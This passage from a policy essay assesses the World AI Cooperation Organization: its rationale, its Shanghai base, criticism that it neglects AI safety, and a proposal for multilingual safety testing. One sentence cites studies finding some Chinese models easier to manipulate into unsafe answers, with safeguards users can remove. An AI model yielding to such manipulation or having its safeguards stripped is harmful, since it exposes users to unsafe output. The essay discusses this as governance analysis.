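WAICO's signatories could answer that the alternatives were never open to them on equal terms. The G7 is a club of rich democracies that invites guests. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, aimed at developing countries. The Global Partnership grew out of principles written at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and most WAICO signatories had no vote on those principles. The UN does include everyone, but Magliveras complains that its discussions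 lead to no binding rules and says it is no wonder that newcomers try to take over its role.

This explains why governments would want another forum, but it explains less well why that forum should be separate from existing organisations and based in Shanghai. Chinese officials' stated reason in 2025 was that China, and Shanghai in particular, had a "first-mover advantage" in AI, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. American diplomacy has also made China's task easier. Basu describes how the Trump administration has cut the State Department's digital diplomacy staff and withdrawn from several international groups in the field.

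The complaint that WAICO does little for safety is harder to answer. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Blablová sees it mostly as a way to group projects that China was already running with individual countries. Addressing AI risks is one of its four purposes, but the functions Magliveras lists do not include testing models, investigating accidents or warning members about a dangerous release. The non-binding 2025 Action Plan offered more on safety than the treaty that followed it.

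Supporters can point out that most members have no frontier developers to regulate and more urgent uses for their money. That is true of Lesotho, but the argument is less convincing for China, whose companies make the models that other members will use, sometimes with safeguards that users can easily remove. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to manipulate into giving unsafe answers than comparable Western ones.

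WAICO could help because its members are customers of Chinese developers. If the Council asked developers for safety results in Swahili or Khmer before recommending a model on its matching platform, the developers would have a commercial reason to produce them. China would find it hard to object on grounds of sovereignty, since its own regulators require test results from any company that wants to launch a chatbot in China.
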